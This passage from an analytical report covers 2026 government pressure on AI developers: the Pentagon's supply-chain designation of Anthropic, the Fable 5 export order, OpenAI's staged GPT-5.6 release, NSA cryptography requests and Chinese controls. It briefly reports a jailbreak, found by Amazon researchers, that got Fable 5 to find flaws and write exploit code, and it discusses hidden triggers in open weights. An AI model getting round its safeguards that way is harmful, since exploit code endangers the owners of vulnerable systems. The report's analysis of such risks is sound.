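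Anthropic had also told the court that it had no hidden way to switch Claude off. The majority replied that the department would need new versions, and that Anthropic could change Claude's behaviour in each one. Every developer whose models a government can't train for itself can do the same, including the American companies that supply other countries' ministries.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" must refer to hostile and deceptive acts because it follows words such as "sabotage" in the statute. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern. The concern seems justified because every major developer trains its models to refuse some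 requests. The majority's definition could therefore cover all of these developers, and each would avoid the label only if the secretary chose not to apply it.

The two courts also disagreed about free speech. The D.C. Circuit held that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. The courts may have differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin was also judging the president's order and the ban on contractors, which the two men had announced in openly angry posts. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the FASCSA designation, and it deferred more to the department on national security. It said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

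On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse notes that since 2018 the court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

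For now, the FASCSA designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban, so civilian agencies can still buy Claude.

### What happened to the restrictions

The Pentagon replaced Claude during the court case. By June it had completed about two-thirds of the move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic by 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported the next day that the department expected to finish within weeks. Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the restrictions wouldn't return, because Lin's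 ruling doesn't require the department to use Claude.

Anthropic's two restrictions applied only while the Pentagon used Claude, so the parts that went beyond the law lapsed when it stopped using the model. The Constitution, surveillance statutes and the department's own directive on autonomous weapons still apply to whatever model it uses. OpenAI's and Google's clauses add some limits, at least on paper.

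The government was more flexible when Anthropic had something it couldn't easily get elsewhere. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong cyber abilities. Lin's order cites news reports that the NSA and NASA soon began deploying it, and records "productive and constructive" talks between Amodei and senior White House officials. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so one of the department's agencies was reportedly adopting an Anthropic model while the department called the company a risk. The order doesn't give the terms, so it's unclear whether the NSA accepted the two restrictions.

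If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's wording, the Pentagon would have had a harder choice. It could have accepted the restrictions, tried to compel one of the companies, or downloaded an open-weight model and trained away its refusals. A united refusal might therefore have kept the most capable models out of some uses, but it couldn't have kept AI out of them altogether.

Because Anthropic was privately owned, nobody in the government could dismiss Amodei the way the CIA and the BND could dismiss the managers of Crypto AG. Independence let the company refuse, explain its reasons in public and put the government's emails before a judge, whereas a state-owned Anthropic would be very unlikely to have sued its owner. But the government could still make refusal expensive without owning shares, because it was a customer and the designation let it put pressure on other customers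 too.

### Could a Chinese developer refuse?

Yang's 2019 article on Huawei found no Chinese company that had publicly refused a security demand and stayed in the country. Even if no Chinese AI developer has publicly refused since, that would be weak evidence that they always comply, because a company that talked an official out of a request would have to keep quiet about it. DeepSeek's firmness with state-owned investors suggests a successful Chinese company can sometimes say no, at least in business matters.

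Anthropic's refusal became public because the company was free to announce it and a court then published the evidence. A Chinese developer probably couldn't announce a refusal, and a court there probably wouldn't publish the evidence. Foreign customers therefore can't tell whether a Chinese developer has refused a government demand, given in to one or never received one. American secrecy can have the same effect, as it did in Yahoo's case.

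A government may not need the developer's permission to use a model with open weights. The licence for some of DeepSeek's early models forbade military use, but the company released R1 under a licence without that restriction, so a military unit can download the model without giving DeepSeek a chance to refuse.

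## Cutting off access: the Fable 5 order, GPT-5.6 and Beijing's counterparts

Three months after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Commerce Department stopped the company from offering its two newest models to foreigners. Anthropic had released the two, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026, and both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

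### The order of 12 June

The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on a Friday. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to NewsTimes (2026), which reposted a Bloomberg report.

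The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It left its older models running. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, posted the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a message every minute. The model stopped answering at 9.59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

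Lutnick had used an *is-informed letter*, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet, without giving them a copy, wasn't an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department didn't already have that power.

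An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. But the controls lasted only 18 days, so the question may stay open until the department imposes such controls again.

### A bypass found by Amazon

Lutnick's letter said that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter didn't explain why officials thought so. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards.

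Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, had found the jailbreak. It got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when Anthropic repeated the test, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the order kept very little from Chinese intelligence that it couldn't already get from Chinese models.

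Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government may have worried about what else a jailbreak could unlock. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks. He also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, didn't have to approve an is-informed letter, as S&P Global (2026) reports. The government's evaluation isn't public, so outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's.

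### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which says that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. Four days later Lutnick lifted all the controls, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

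By then Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks dangerous requests. The company says it stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic also promised to:

- give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards;
- report serious jailbreaks quickly;
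- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Nobody has published a list of conditions, so it isn't clear which of these promises the government required. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). "Alignment" could mean better protection against hackers or something much broader.

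Ending the licence requirement did not restore everyone's access. A week later, Mythos 5 was still available only to some American organisations, and Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its foreign partners could have it. By then the department was influencing access to the model without a formal order.

### Safety measure or warning to allies

The administration says it acted against a dangerous capability after first trying to persuade Anthropic. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An expert hacker can do great damage to a hospital or a power grid, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the best human experts. A government that learned of a possible way round the model's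 safeguards had some reason to act before it had all the details.

A separate IAPP article disputes the charge that the government was targeting its allies. Americans also lost access, and any order under export law will distinguish between Americans and foreigners, whatever its purpose, because the law itself does.

But this defence makes the choice of law look worse. The order was meant to keep the models from hostile intelligence services, yet it would have let an American criminal use Fable 5 while blocking a Canadian hospital's security team from using it. A former American official called it "absurd" that Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China while barring Canadians in the United States from a leading model. More than 100 American and allied security experts asked the government to lift the controls, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

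Defense One (2026) describes a report that the American government's own red teams at the NSA, which attack American systems to find their weak points, also lost access to Mythos. They had been using it through Anthropic's programme for selected defenders, which by then included about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

European governments objected mainly to the lack of warning. A European Commission spokesman told Euronews that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder reports. Britain and the EU asked for exemptions, but the administration was reportedly unwilling to give Britain one, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reports.

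Fortune (2026), in an article on European executives, suggests that the order may have had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Two weeks later, the government restricted a model from Anthropic's rival OpenAI for similar reasons, which is some evidence against this, although it did so through a request rather than an order.

### A request to OpenAI

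In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Fortune's report on the launch (2026) says OpenAI gave officials the names of customers for approval. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects to making this the long-term default because it keeps good tools from the people who defend computer systems. In OpenAI's tests the model found flaws in two web browsers but didn't build a complete working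 attack by itself.

CAISI, the government's testing centre, then ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a source who said the government had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted." President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary testing and ruled out compulsory licences for new models. By the official account, OpenAI acted voluntarily when it delayed the model for two weeks and let officials choose its customers at their request.

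### The NSA and the weaknesses in encryption

In December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (as recounted in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). This request went further because it concerned research rather than a product.

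The two companies replied on 5 December with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had reported these to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They did not announce a pause, and they endorsed the argument that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

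*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that it's unclear whether every company stopped. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. VandeHei also writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, "like a secret regulatory regime". He doesn't name the models, and he approves of the caution. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

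A foreign customer might be suspicious of the NSA's motives, because the agency breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. If the companies told it about the weaknesses months before the public knew, it had a head start much like the one China's 48-hour reporting rule may give the Ministry of State Security, although the American companies apparently reported voluntarily. But no public evidence shows that the NSA exploited the weaknesses. On 2 December it urged organisations to move at once to newer encryption that doesn't share them, which it would have had good reason not to do if it wanted to keep them useful.

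### Why companies agree to requests

The Fable 5 order was legal compulsion, although its legal basis was doubtful. The requests to OpenAI and the cryptographers relied on leverage, which depended on what a company expected to happen if it refused.

OpenAI had just seen an example, as Fable 5 was still switched off around the world when OpenAI announced its limited release. At the July hearing, Kessler was asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. He said companies knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". An is-informed letter is a particularly useful threat because one department can send it privately, without the other departments' approval and before any court has considered it.

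OpenAI may have had reasons other than fear for staging the release. According to Axios' source, it had been discussing the release with officials since before the Fable 5 order. It was also offering the government a stake in the company. The Information reported that Sam Altman told staff a staged release was the quickest way to a wide one. He may also have thought the government's concern was reasonable. Anthropic had itself kept the first version of Mythos from the public in April.

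Nobody can tell from one case how much each reason mattered. A refusal would have been more informative. The cryptography request may have produced a partial refusal, since the companies publicly defended the research they had reportedly been asked to stop, which they could do more safely together than alone.

Democrats in Congress complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law with a transparent procedure. Such a law would give the government more formal power than it has now, but it would also let companies and foreign customers read the rules in advance and perhaps appeal decisions.

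### Beijing considers its own limits

Chinese officials were discussing their own restrictions that summer. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, describes meetings between the Ministry of Commerce and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. They discussed limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced models, open and closed, and treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. Officials were also very worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. In April the state planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders.

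On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, including 23 that concern AI, large language models among them. The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The ministry said the change was routine and wasn't aimed at any country.

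The draft is almost the reverse of the American order. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to Chinese state television as saying that foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and APIs. The controls would apply when a company transfers the technology itself or licenses it for use on foreign servers. DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, so Beijing was evidently still allowing some releases.

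If China adopts the rule, it will gain a clear legal way to hold back the next set of weights and could push foreign users towards hosted services. The draft may simply be meant to protect valuable technology, as American chip controls are, but it would still increase Beijing's power over foreign users.

### Chinese suspicion of American technology

China's accusations against American suppliers closely resemble the American case against Huawei. In July 2025 the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign-made chips, devices and software might contain planted backdoors, a description broad enough to cover American AI services. At the end of that month the CAC summoned Nvidia, whose chips train most leading AI models, over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China.

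The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for advanced chips to include location tracking, and claimed that American experts had said Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was ready to use. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either, and Nvidia denied building backdoors or kill switches into its chips. The lawmakers had proposed adding tracking to future chips, which doesn't show that existing chips have it. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, just as some of Huawei's American critics wanted to help its competitors.

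The Chinese company Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July 2026, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Some employees had presumably been using it, even though Anthropic had been trying to block Chinese companies' access.

### When the customer's owner matters

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies controlled from countries where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. The rule includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in those countries. It applies wherever the customer operates, so a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore loses access.

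Anthropic argued that such customers could be forced to share data or help intelligence services. They could also use Claude's answers to train competing models (distillation). The argument is the same one Americans make about DeepSeek, applied to a buyer instead of a seller. It relies on Chinese law rather than on evidence about any particular customer.

The 50% test is easy to apply but crude. It would not catch influence like the Chinese state's over ByteDance's subsidiary, which comes through a 1% stake, yet it could cover a subsidiary in Singapore that has no contact with the Chinese government. The Fable 5 order used nationality instead, which was cruder still because it treated a British engineer at an American bank the same as a Russian intelligence officer.

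### The choice for a buyer in a third country

A Brazilian hospital choosing a model can't remove the risk of foreign interference, but it can choose which kind it would rather face.

| | American model on its developer's servers | Chinese model on its developer's servers | Chinese weights on the hospital's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can a government cut it off?** | Yes, as in June 2026 | Yes, though the October draft leaves such services alone | Only from future releases |
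| **Can that government seek the hospital's data from the developer?** | Yes | Yes | No, because the developer doesn't have it |
| **Can outsiders look for a hidden trigger?** | Only by questioning the model | Only by questioning the model | Yes, but no method is certain to find one |

Safety measures can add to the data risk. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks.

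A buyer can still lose access to an American model that runs on rented servers in its own country. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note by a body that advises the French government, warns that hosting an American service in France wouldn't stop Washington from having it switched off. It also cites a French judge at the International Criminal Court who lost access to American digital services after the United States imposed sanctions on him. To avoid this risk, the buyer needs its own copy of the model's weights, which Anthropic doesn't sell.

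The loss of Fable 5 was at least visible and limited. Customers knew within hours, could switch to an older Claude model, and had Fable 5 back in less than three weeks. A hospital can prepare for this by practising with a second model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to find every program that calls such a model, including other suppliers' products that use it in the background. A longer ban covering all of a developer's models would be much more serious, but the hospital would still know about it.

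A trigger planted in downloaded weights would give no such warning. Nobody has shown that any major Chinese developer has planted one, whereas the American withdrawal did happen. The hospital is therefore comparing a demonstrated risk with a suspected one that could do more harm.

A sensible compromise might be to use the American model every day and keep the Chinese weights as a backup. This would work well in ordinary disputes, such as the one over Fable 5. But the hospital might first turn to the backup during a serious international crisis, when a government that had kept a backdoor in reserve would have the most reason to use it. The hospital should therefore test the backup beforehand and keep it away from systems that could harm patients, or choose an open model from a country unlikely to be involved in such a crisis.
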